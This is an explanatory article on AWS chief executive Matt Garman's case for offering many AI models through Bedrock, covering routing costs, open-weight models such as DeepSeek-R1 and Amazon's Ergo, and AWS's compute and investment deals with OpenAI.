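# Matt Garman on model choice: Bedrock, open-weight models and OpenAI on AWS

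## Bedrock and Garman's argument that no single model suits every task

Matt Garman is the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. He joined Amazon as an intern in 2005 and was AWS's first product manager, according to Axios' *Amazon's "any model you want" strategy*, and has run AWS since June 2024. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 37 percent more than a year earlier, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*. By December, Haranas (2026) was describing it as a $184 billion company in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*.

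Garman argues that no single AI model will suit every use, and that companies should choose among many models on one platform. AWS sells such a platform, Amazon Bedrock, which by October 2026 offered more than a hundred models, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Garman's predecessor, Adam Selipsky, had already said in AFP's *Race for AI isn't zero-sum, says Amazon cloud boss* that "there is simply not going to be one model to rule them all". Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's dealings with its sales partners, used almost the same words in October 2026.

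### One request, from application to model and back

Suppose an insurer uses an application built on a model to summarise claim letters. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Some model developers, the companies that train models, publish the weights, so others can run these open-weight models on their own machines under the licence. Other developers keep the weights private, and a cloud provider can offer such a closed model only by agreement with its developer. Bedrock offers both kinds. The insurer will barely notice the difference, because AWS sells Bedrock as a "fully managed" service, meaning that AWS runs the model while the customer pays by use and handles no servers.

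When a clerk opens a letter, the application sends the letter's text, an instruction and the name of a model to an endpoint, the address at which one program reaches another. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* sets limits for each account, so AWS has to check that the insurer is within its quota and allowed to use that model. The insurer can keep this traffic inside a virtual private cloud (VPC), its own closed-off network within AWS, and switch on Guardrails, filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out.

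Then a chip in an AWS data centre runs the trained model on the letter to produce a summary, a step called inference. The insurer never learns which chip was used. In late 2025 Garman said, in CRN's *AWS Trainium3 AI Is 'The Best Inference Platform In The World'* (2025), that Amazon's own Trainium2 chips already handled more than half of Bedrock's tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The summary comes back to the application, and AWS bills the insurer for the tokens the model read and wrote.

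If the letter and instruction come to 3,000 tokens and the summary to 300, the job would have cost about a tenth of a cent in August 2026 with OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The price list on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* page then showed Luna at $0.22 per million tokens read and $1.32 per million written. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's top general model on that list, cost $5.50 and $33, or 2.6 cents for the same letter. Bedrock puts its models behind one programming interface, according to The Stack's *AWS adds cost controls, cross-region inference bursts to Bedrock*, so moving from Sol to Luna mostly means changing the model name in the request and then checking whether the summaries are still good enough.

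A few cents can add up with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools and data, with limited human direction. One job can require many requests, and the customer can in principle pick a different model for each. AWS sells AgentCore, a separate set of parts for building agents.

### Garman's case, 2024 to 2026

When Axios interviewed Garman in October 2024, Microsoft and Google were spending billions on their own models and services, and Amazon looked late. Garman said the restraint was deliberate. "Everybody launched chatbots," he said, while AWS asked what platform its customers would want to build on. AWS expected that "people want to use small models and big models" and that customers' data and intellectual property would be what "ultimately differentiated whatever they built". The point about data matters more to the argument than the point about size. If competitors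 can all rent the same model, it gives none of them an edge, and the sensible place to invest is wherever their data is stored, which for many companies is AWS.

Two months later Garman took questions from analysts at re:Invent, AWS's yearly conference. Customers "are going to use a wide range of models", he said in Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman Q&A*. They would fine-tune some (train them further on their own data) and build others from scratch. He also found some interest in distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) to make models small enough to run on a company's own premises. But he argued that the scale of AI makes it better suited to the cloud.

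By late 2025 Garman had made the argument about how cloud companies behave. He told CRN that rival clouds "want to own everything", whereas AWS lets customers combine its parts with other companies' products. His example was Google's Gemini, which developers can use with AgentCore. Gemini is an odd example to use in support of Bedrock, because in August 2026 the Google section of AWS's price list contained only Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, so AWS customers who wanted Gemini had to buy it elsewhere.

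At the HumanX conference in April 2026, Garman predicted that companies would combine models suited to planning, reasoning and code generation, with the cloud provider directing each piece of work to the right one, according to Digital Today, which relayed a TechCrunch report. This practice, known as model routing, sends each task to the model that does it well enough at the lowest cost. The prediction goes further than his 2024 claim because it implies that even a company with one use for AI would want several models.

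Later that month, the newsletter Stratechery interviewed Garman together with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked whether AWS had ended up neutral among model developers on purpose or by luck. "A little bit on purpose," Garman said. He added that AWS had always counted its partners' success as its own, and that "choice is important, and that way the best products win".

"A little bit" seems about right. AWS did have the habit, having resold other companies' databases and security software long before it sold anyone's language model. But Amazon also had no leading model of its own to promote, so it lost little by praising choice. In December 2024 it replaced its Titan models with a new family, Nova, which Garman called a "leap forward" from what came before.

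AWS also competes in its partners' markets. Garman told Fortune (2026) that AWS could build "a handful" of successful applications, though the vast majority would come from others. Amazon also holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and in December 2026 it released its own open-weight model, Ergo. In *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, observed that Amazon often makes in-house versions of services it offers customers. According to Digital Today's paraphrase, Garman said at HumanX that competing with partners is unavoidable in this industry and that AWS does not give its own products an unfair advantage.

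### Three claims in one slogan

"No one model to rule them all" can mean that no model is best at every task, or that no developer will stay ahead of the others. AWS also uses the phrase to advise customers to buy models through a platform like Bedrock. A customer could accept both claims and still reject that advice.

Even if different tasks call for different models, one developer may make all of them. OpenAI sold Luna, a middle model called Terra, and Sol at the same time, with a 25-fold price gap between the cheapest and the most expensive, so a customer could choose a suitable model for each task without leaving OpenAI. The claim that the lead passes from one developer to another is a reason to be able to switch developers quickly, but a customer who uses one model at a time on a short contract can do that.

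Even if both are true, Bedrock is one of several ways to act on them. A company can open an account with each developer, or use a third-party gateway, which is software that passes requests to whichever model the company selects. The Stack reports that many organisations had adopted such gateways to track their costs. Garman himself told Stratechery that AWS customers were building agents that "just call directly to the OpenAI model", outside Bedrock.

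Garman's advice also depends on premises about switching models, security and price. A single interface and set of permissions make switching easier, but the customer still has the tedious work of rewriting instructions and retesting results for the new model. The security premise is strongest for a bank or hospital whose data is already in AWS, behind controls its auditors know.

The case for Bedrock on price is more mixed than AWS's marketing suggests. AWS charged the same for OpenAI's frontier models as OpenAI did for its own data residency tier, so on that comparison the list price gave no reason to prefer Bedrock. Some customers can still benefit financially through their AWS contracts. Large customers often commit to spending a certain sum with AWS in return for discounts. In *Amazon Bedrock 'Economics' And AWS Cost Savings Fueling AI Workloads* (Haranas, 2026), Ryan Ries of Mission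 Cloud, a firm that sells AWS services, says that spending on Bedrock counts in full towards that sum. This saves money for a company in danger of missing its commitment, but not for a start-up without one.

So the advice is sound for a fairly specific kind of customer, of which AWS has plenty: a company that already keeps its data on AWS and has a spending commitment to use up. But AWS also profits if everyone else believes the advice, because it earns money on each Bedrock request, whichever model is used. Garman is open about this. He told CRN, speaking of partners who build on AWS, that "our business grows when their business grows". He could still be right, but AWS's financial interest is a good reason to look at the numbers.

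### What routing saves

The case for mixing models is easiest to test on cost. Suppose an attempt costs *c* with a cheap model and *C* with a frontier model. The cheap model tries each task first, and if it fails, which happens with probability *p*, the frontier model redoes the task. The average cost is then *c* + *pC*, compared with *C* for using the frontier model every time. Trying the cheap model first therefore saves money when *c/C* is less than 1 − *p*, the cheap model's chance of success.

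If Luna and Sol use the same number of tokens, *c/C* is 0.04, and routing saves money as long as Luna fails less than 96 percent of the time.

Somebody also has to notice the failures. If checking an answer costs *d*, the condition becomes (*c* + *d*)/*C* < 1 − *p*. Suppose the insurer has Sol read each letter with Luna's summary and return a 20-token verdict. That check costs 1.9 cents, or 71 percent of the cost of having Sol write the summary. Routing then saves money only if Luna fails less than about 25 percent of the time. Missed failures also do harm. The figures below are for 1,000 letters and assume that the cheap model fails on one in five and, for simplicity, that Sol never does.

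| Method | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Sol for every letter | $26.40 | – |
| Luna first, free and perfect check | $6.34 | 76% |
| Luna first, Sol checks every summary | $25.15 | 5% |
| Luna first, free check that misses a tenth of failures, each costing the insurer $1 | $25.81 | 2% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano first, free and perfect check | $5.53 | 79% |

Routing works well when output is easy to check, as with code that can be run against tests, but badly when only a careful reader can spot a mistake.

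The last row is relevant to whether customers need models from many developers. Nearly all the saving comes from having a cheap model at all, whoever made it. Nemotron 3 Nano, an open-weight model, cost about a quarter as much as Luna for this job, but using it adds only three percentage points to the saving, because most of the remaining cost is redoing failed letters with Sol. If Nemotron failed on just over 23% of letters and Luna on 20%, Nemotron would save no more than Luna.

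Comparing models by token price can also be misleading. Altman told Stratechery that GPT-5.5 cost more per token than GPT-5.4 but needed far fewer tokens for the same answer. On Bedrock it cost twice as much per token, so it was cheaper for any job where it used less than half as many tokens.

Reported savings are smaller than the table's best case. A speaker in Conffab's *Orbital Lasers vs For Loops*, a conference talk on matching models to tasks, said that retrying failures on a stronger model often saves around 33 percent. Terra costs 40 percent as much as Sol, so by the formula, trying Terra first would save 33 percent if it failed on 27 percent of jobs, which is a believable rate for a mid-range model.

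AWS announced its own version, smart routing, on 1 December 2026. It assesses each request and picks a model beforehand, instead of trying the cheap one first and retrying. EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026) reports savings of up to 50 percent and a "shadow mode" that lets customers compare the router's choices with their live traffic before relying on them. *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能 智慧模型路由助企業大砍半數成本* (何, 2026) puts the saving at 40 to 50 percent compared with always using the strongest model of the same family. This is good evidence that no one model is the right buy for every task, but because the comparison is within one family, it doesn't support the idea that a customer needs models from several developers.

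### Frontier demand, long catalogues and a platform that failed

In a joint interview with Garman, Altman told Stratechery he was surprised by "how much of the total market demand is at the absolute frontier", the most awkward fact for Garman's argument, though Altman did not know whether it would last. He said more customers were asking OpenAI for extra capacity at any price than were arguing about the price. Garman agreed that everybody currently wanted frontier models, because useful work required them. But he predicted that "over time, you will have a mix of models", with small, fast ones doing things that the latest OpenAI models could not yet do and very large ones working on problems like curing cancer. He compared this to computing, where extremely expensive machines gave way to billions of phones.

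In April 2026, Garman conceded that the mix had mostly yet to arrive. There have been signs of change since. 何 cites an October survey by the data software company Cloudera in which 89 percent of companies had cut back or redesigned AI projects because of cost. Kelly (2026) reports in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* that AWS presented its new spending limits as a response to rising inference bills from agents. Both Cloudera and AWS sell remedies for the problem they describe, but the complaint about cost differs from what Altman was hearing in spring.

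A second objection comes from people who build agents. An agent depends on its harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and permissions. Katelyn Lesse and Angela Jiang, who lead Anthropic's developer platform, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang* that developers should tune a harness to one family of models rather than route across several. Altman likewise no longer regards harness and model as entirely separable. Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in keeping customers on their own models, but AWS has acted on the same view. It built its Bedrock Managed Agents product with OpenAI alone, and when Stratechery asked about a similar service for other models, Garman said only that AWS was "focused on doing this with OpenAI right now". If harnesses and models become more closely tied, customers will gain less and less from changing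 only the model's name in a request.

A hundred models is a lot to choose from, and Garman acknowledged this to analysts in 2024, saying AWS would have "to keep getting better about helping customers choose the right thing". He mentioned routing and A/B testing, in which a company gives two models the same kind of work and compares the outcomes. AWS announced a first routing feature that same week, but two years later smart routing was still in a preview that customers needed approval to join. Customers may not need a hundred models, though. Garman told Stratechery, while explaining why few people ever program AI chips directly, that the great bulk of inference runs on "one of a handful of models". He was talking about the whole market, and individual companies may differ.

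A platform also has to be reliable, and for a while Bedrock wasn't. The Information's *How Six AWS Engineers Rebuilt Bedrock to Challenge Microsoft*, published in September 2026, cites people with knowledge of the matter who said that in early 2025 customers were getting repeated error messages and sometimes waited weeks for computing capacity. Only months earlier, Garman had told Axios of "a real explosion" in people building on Bedrock. Having many models gives customers some protection if one developer falls behind or raises its prices, but not if Bedrock itself returns an error. A customer who had followed the advice fully and kept every model on Bedrock would have had nowhere else to send the request.

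## Open-weight models on AWS: DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Amazon's Ergo

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. DeepSeek also released distilled versions with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which it made by training smaller open-weight models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, on text generated by R1.

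A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, lost about $600 billion, or 17 percent, of its market value in a day. CRN's *AWS Adds DeepSeek's R1 AI Model To Amazon Bedrock, SageMaker* (2025) attributes the fall to R1's low training cost, less than $6 million against more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. That comparison understates DeepSeek's spending, because its figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 from, and left out earlier research and failed attempts. But the weights were free to download, so anyone who doubted the model could try it.

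Garman responded on LinkedIn, writing, "We've always believed that no single model is right for every use case," and adding that customers could expect "all kinds of new options" in future. R1 suited his argument well, because hardly any AWS customer could have planned for it, and a company locked into one developer would have been unable to use it.

### Running R1 on AWS

AWS offered R1 by 30 January, ten days after its release, though customers had to do some of the setup themselves. They could deploy the full model through Bedrock Marketplace on servers they chose and paid for. The servers had to be large because R1, at one byte per parameter, takes up about 671 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips hold in total. Customers could also use Custom Model Import, which lets them bring their own weights into Bedrock. In his post, Garman recommended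 it for the distilled Llama versions, and recommended SageMaker, AWS's service for training and deploying models, for the Qwen ones.

The fully managed version followed on 10 March. By then, thousands of customers had deployed R1 models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*. In the same post, AWS calls itself the first cloud provider to offer R1 as a "fully managed, generally available model". That claim depends heavily on the words "generally available". Del Rey (2025) reported in *Amazon is jumping on the DeepSeek wave* that Microsoft said it would offer R1 on the same Thursday that AWS listed it, and that the chip company Cerebras had started earlier that week.

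DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change or sell a model without asking permission, so AWS and every competitor could add it within days. R1 is decent evidence that customers should be able to switch models quickly, but it gave them no particular reason to do so on AWS.

Where a customer ran R1 mattered a great deal for privacy. Questions typed into DeepSeek's own app go to DeepSeek, whose privacy policy allows it to store the data in China. When AWS runs the weights, questions go to an AWS server instead, and the weights, which are just a file of numbers, cannot send data to DeepSeek. AWS says that it shares neither inputs nor outputs with model developers, and at launch it ran the managed version from three American regions, in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. Hosting R1 on AWS does not change behavior it learned in training, which is a matter for security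 testing.

AWS's sales staff apparently had a different message. Business Insider reported in March 2025 that internal AWS guidance told employees to raise DeepSeek's privacy risks and to pitch Amazon's Nova models. The privacy warning is fair for customers considering DeepSeek's app, but by AWS's own account most of it doesn't apply to R1 on Bedrock, so for Bedrock customers the guidance is mainly a pitch for Nova.

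In public AWS put this more gently. Ankur Mehrotra, an AWS director, told Del Rey that R1 takes longer because it "spends more time thinking", which suits some applications, while others need the quick answers that Amazon's Nova gives. That is a reasonable description of the trade-off, but it also steers customers who want speed towards Amazon's own model. There is nothing wrong with AWS recommending that model, but customers who hear it talk about choice should know that it has its own models to sell.

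### gpt-oss, and what "price-performant" means

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The numbers in the names are rough parameter counts in billions. The larger model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop has. Users can set how much either model reasons before it answers.

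AWS had never sold an OpenAI model before gpt-oss. Microsoft still held rights over OpenAI's closed models, but AWS could sell gpt-oss because OpenAI published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to run the models and charge for it. "OpenAI is coming to AWS," Garman wrote on LinkedIn, according to CRN's *AWS CEO*. This somewhat overstated the news, since the weights were available to everybody, and Microsoft's Azure and several smaller hosts offered the same two models at the same time.

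Since AWS couldn't claim to be the only host, Garman talked about value. He said that OpenAI's new models on Bedrock were "3X more price-performant than the comparable Gemini model" and "5X more price-performant than DeepSeek R1".

Price-performance normally means a test score divided by a cost. If two models score the same and one costs a fifth as much, the cheaper one is five times as price-performant. The result depends on which test is used and on whether the cost is per token or per finished job, which can differ a lot for models that reason at length. Garman's post, as CRN quotes it, doesn't identify the test, the prices, who did the measuring or which Gemini model was used, although Google sold several at very different prices. AWS's launch post (2025) omits both figures and describes performance only as "comparable to leading alternatives".

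The direction of the second claim is believable, because the larger gpt-oss model has less than a fifth of R1's parameters and should be a good deal cheaper to run. But the "5X" figure comes with no explanation of how it was measured, so it deserves about as much weight as any other advertising figure.

Still, Garman was now using R1 as the expensive old model to beat, barely six months after promoting it as the model that had captured the industry's imagination. If the lead among open-weight models changes that quickly, his argument for being able to switch models seems stronger than his calculations.

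### Chinese models on Bedrock

AWS kept adding open-weight models, many of them Chinese. In September 2025 it added Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. In December it added eighteen more at once, the largest single expansion in Bedrock's history according to TechRepublic's *AWS re:Invent Day 2*. The developers included Google, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Forrester's *What we saw at AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025) also lists Alibaba, MiniMax and Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot. AWS added six more Chinese models in February 2026, and Herrera found it still selling Chinese models that December.

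Customers seem to want open-weight models. Databricks, a data software company, runs a gateway through which its customers call models from many developers. The share of that traffic going to open-weight models rose from 7.3 percent in July 2026 to 30.9 percent in November, as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, which Millward also cites, 59 percent of senior executives said AI spending had significantly exceeded their budgets or expectations, by 24 percent on average. Companies that use a gateway are probably quicker than most to change models, so the Databricks figure likely overstates the shift in the wider market, but this is unlikely to be the only reason for a fourfold rise in four months.

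Some of this demand may never reach AWS, because companies can run open-weight models on laptops without paying per token. Presidio, a New York firm that sells and installs technology for other companies, told Millward that it was giving about fifty of its heaviest AI users laptops powerful enough to run small models locally.

The Chinese models also pose a political problem. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is a common technique, but the agencies complained that these companies had used it to copy American developers' work. In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI published posts on how they defend their models against distillation.

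This puts AWS in an odd position. It sells Claude and GPT models, and its parent company owns stakes in both developers, but it also sells models from companies accused of copying American ones. By Garman's logic that is simply choice, and a customer comparing prices may not care how a model was trained. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably do, since they aren't paid for requests that go to a cheaper copy, while AWS is paid either way.

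Customers' more practical worry is whether the models will stay available. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) cites a WIRED report of possible US restrictions on Chinese AI companies. Such restrictions might force a bank that had built its software on Qwen to replace the model at short notice. Amazon sells its own solution to this problem.

### From Nova to Ergo

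Amazon's record with its own models is uneven. It launched Nova in December 2024. Goldman (2024) wrote in *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan* that the launch followed nearly two years of speculation about whether Amazon would ever release a competitive family. A year later Amazon released four Nova 2 models, which it said offered "industry-leading price-performance" (Amazon, 2025). It also introduced Nova Forge, which lets companies add their own data while a Nova model is still in training. Garman applied his 2024 argument about data to this Amazon offering, telling Axios that customers kept asking for a frontier model "that actually just understands my data" (*Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips*, 2025).

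Little happened for the next year. In July 2026 Amazon shut its AGI lab, and "everyone thought Nova is dead", Florian Brand says in Lambert (2026), *Podcast #21*, a conversation about open-weight models.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Garman opened the re:Invent keynote that day, but Peter DeSantis, the Amazon senior vice president in charge of AI models and chips, introduced the model. Garman's theme was agents. "We think about agents as the customers," he told Furrier (2026) in an interview before the keynote, for *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, concluded that AWS wants to be the foundation for agents' work even when the agents run on another company's model. On that reading, Ergo is useful but not central to Garman's plan.

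Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time, because it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many smaller networks of which only a few work on any given token. This reduces the computation per token, but the whole model must still fit in memory, which takes about 1.1 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Customers can download the weights, though few own a machine that could run the model. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), notes that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips and that it's unclear how easily it will run elsewhere at first.

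On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. To summarize a 3,000-token letter in 300 tokens, the insurer would pay 0.39 cents, nearly four times the August price of OpenAI's small model Luna and about a seventh of Sol's. Amazon built Ergo for writing software and for long tasks that an agent carries out alone, rather than for summaries.

In the keynote, DeSantis conceded that Ergo trails the newest closed models but called it "close", as Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*. Readers can check this claim against the scores Amazon (2026) published. The table shows some of them and includes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest of the other open-weight models, for comparison. Amazon ran most of the tests itself.

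| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 |

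"Close" describes Ergo's results on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA. On Ultra Long Horizon, FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench Science, Ergo gets less than half the best closed model's score, even though it is supposed to be for long, difficult tasks. DeSantis also said that Ergo beats the best models of a few months ago. That claim holds up better, since Ergo outscores both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on eleven of the twelve benchmarks Amazon reports.

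Ergo beats Kimi on all three of the tests that Amazon wrote, but Kimi wins eight of the nine public ones. Amazon says its own tasks are the most objective measure, because it drew them from real work across its businesses and kept their data out of training. That may be right, since developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and Moonshot may have done so. But Amazon's researchers also knew what sort of work Amazon does, and could have built Ergo to be good at it. Lambert puts Kimi ahead on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, with a score in the low 40s against about 38 for Ergo. He also calls Ergo the best showing by an American open-weight model in a while.

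Ergo does well on cost. On AI SWE, a set of software tasks, it averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task, against $1.58 and 21.7 minutes for Kimi. AWS says Ergo costs a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which implies about $14 per task for Opus. By the measure Garman applied to gpt-oss, Ergo has nearly eight times the price-performance of Opus. That measure doesn't show the difference in failure rates, which are 35 percent for Ergo and 15 percent for Opus.

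A company can also combine models. Suppose it tries Ergo first and hands the failures to Opus, with automatic tests that catch every failure at no cost. The average task then costs $1.41 + 0.346 × $14.10, or $6.29, which is 55 percent less than using Opus for everything. With Kimi in Ergo's place, the saving is 47 percent. The real savings would be smaller, since the tasks that a cheap model fails are probably the most expensive ones for Opus. Even so, this supports Garman's case for a mix of models better than anything he has offered himself, and the two models come from different developers. Amazon's figures don't show whether a cheap Anthropic model would have worked as well, because the comparison includes no small closed model.

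### A host with a model of its own

DeSantis said customers wanted "a competitive open model from a partner they trust", and Millward lists their concerns as security, regulation and continuity of supply. Lambert recalls Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, making much the same point about dependence on China during an earnings call. AWS therefore sells Chinese models while offering an alternative to customers who worry about them. Its sales guidance of March 2025 took the same approach, but Amazon now has a stronger product to recommend. Forrester had already called AWS a grocery store for models, with Nova as "the store brand".

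Selling its own model doesn't prove that AWS treats other developers badly. Amazon published a table in which a Chinese competitor beats its new model, Ergo, on most public tests, which was more candid than the gpt-oss launch. Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". If so, Ergo gives AWS little power to push other developers out.

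Hardware is a better place to look for favouritism. Ergo is the first model to run on Trainium3SR, a new Amazon system that raises Ergo's speed on Bedrock from about 400 tokens a second to 2,200. DeSantis promised to optimise other models for the system, including those of partners, and to add capacity in the new year. If that hasn't happened for Claude and Kimi a year from now, AWS will struggle to call itself neutral. The same would be true if AWS ever let its smart router choose between Ergo and other developers' models, because AWS would have a stake in the result.

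Lambert suggests that Amazon may be giving Ergo away because a company that makes its own chips gains when models become cheap and interchangeable, since customers still have to pay someone to run them. Ergo's licence lets anyone run, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, but according to The Rundown AI, a company whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell Ergo as a service. That requirement covers Microsoft, Google and practically every other sizeable host, which gives Amazon some control over who is paid to run the model.

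DeepSeek's licence had no such clause, so AWS could put R1 on Bedrock in ten days without asking anyone. It could do the same with gpt-oss. Under terms like Ergo's, AWS would have had to negotiate with DeepSeek first. Brand says licences like this are becoming more common. If other developers adopt them, AWS will need a contract for each new open-weight model, as it already does for closed models.

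## OpenAI on AWS: the $38 billion compute deal, the investment and the models on Bedrock

AWS waited years for a contract to sell OpenAI's closed models, and did a good deal of other business with OpenAI before getting one. *How Amazon got OpenAI back* (Heath, 2026) recounts that Amazon was the first cloud company to work with OpenAI, then a small research lab. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, told Altman in an early email that he "slightly" preferred Microsoft, and Microsoft made its first investment soon afterwards.

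### Computing power, but no closed models

On 3 November 2025 AWS and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would rent $38 billion of computing power from AWS over seven years. OpenAI (2025) said it would start at once and use hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to train new models and run ChatGPT. The companies aimed to have all the capacity in place by the end of 2026, with room to expand later.

Under the deal, OpenAI rented machines from AWS to make products that it sold elsewhere. The deal put no closed OpenAI model on Bedrock. The only OpenAI models available to AWS customers were still the open-weight gpt-oss models, which thousands of them were using by then.

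Spread evenly, $38 billion over seven years is about $5.4 billion a year. AWS took in $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to CRN's *AWS CEO On $38B OpenAI Deal, ChatGPT, Nvidia GPUs*, so the deal was worth roughly 4 percent of its yearly revenue at that rate. The deal was also small for OpenAI, which had committed $250 billion to Microsoft and $300 billion to Oracle, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI inks $38B AI infrastructure deal with AWS* (2025). AWS's share of the three commitments is about 6 percent.

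Garman said that AWS would serve as "a backbone for their AI ambitions" and was "uniquely positioned" to support OpenAI. That is a generous description of a supplier with a 6 percent share, especially as OpenAI also had contracts with Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. OpenAI was using several clouds without depending on any one of them, much as Garman tells companies to do with models.

### How Microsoft's exclusivity ended

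Microsoft had rights over where OpenAI bought computing power and separate rights over who could sell OpenAI's models. AWS could not become a full partner until Microsoft had given up both.

Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's computing power ended first. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023. In January 2025 the two companies dropped that exclusivity, but Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new cloud contracts before going to anyone else. Microsoft gave this up in October 2025 in a revised agreement that also committed OpenAI to buying $250 billion of Azure services. The AWS deal followed within a week.

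Microsoft was still the only cloud company that could sell access to OpenAI's closed models through an application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to call a model. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI described this exclusivity as covering "stateless" APIs, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. A stateless API answers each prompt without keeping any context for the next one. If an insurer's agent asks a customer for a missing document and waits three days for it, the insurer's own software has to store everything about the claim and send it again when the document arrives. A stateful service stores that context itself.

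The wording left room for a product that Amazon and OpenAI announced the same day, the Stateful Runtime Environment, which later became Bedrock Managed Agents. There are good technical reasons to build such a service, but Microsoft's contract probably influenced its design too. When Stratechery interviewed Garman and Altman on Friday 24 April, the interviewer remarked that simply offering OpenAI's models on AWS was probably not allowed. Altman said he felt "very good" about how they had defined the product.

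The distinction stopped mattering on Monday 27 April, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft kept a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI's products still go to Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own until 2030, up to a cap. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) cites a CNBC report that puts OpenAI's share at 20 percent. GeekWire reported in February that this share included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. If it still does, Microsoft receives part of what OpenAI earns from AWS customers who use GPT on Bedrock.

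Stratechery argues that Microsoft agreed because exclusivity was damaging its stake in OpenAI. Many large companies cared most about getting models on the cloud they already used, which had helped Anthropic because its models were on AWS. This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit well with Garman's claim that choice lets "the best products win", because these companies chose a cloud first and then took the best model available there.

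### Amazon's $50 billion investment

Amazon agreed on 27 February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. It paid $15 billion in the first quarter and committed to another $35 billion, which it could pay at any time. An OpenAI stock market listing would force it to pay, as would a milestone that Amazon redacted from the public version of the contract. GeekWire adds that the obligation would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if the two companies ended their unpublished collaboration agreement.

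Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) gives the last two instalments as $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after it. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon didn't identify any milestone. Reaching the milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, so the $13.7 billion looks like a voluntary purchase unless those days straddled the end of June.

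OpenAI was raising $110 billion in that round, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. At that price, $50 billion buys about 6 percent of the company.

OpenAI in turn agreed to spend another $100 billion with AWS over eight years. Amazon said this included about two gigawatts of capacity on its Trainium chips, which, based on SiliconANGLE's figures, is as much electricity as 1.5 million homes use. Together with the 2025 deal, this brings the commitment to $138 billion, or nearly $18 billion a year while both contracts run. That is about a tenth of AWS's annual revenue at its autumn 2026 rate, so OpenAI went from a minor customer to a major one in four months.

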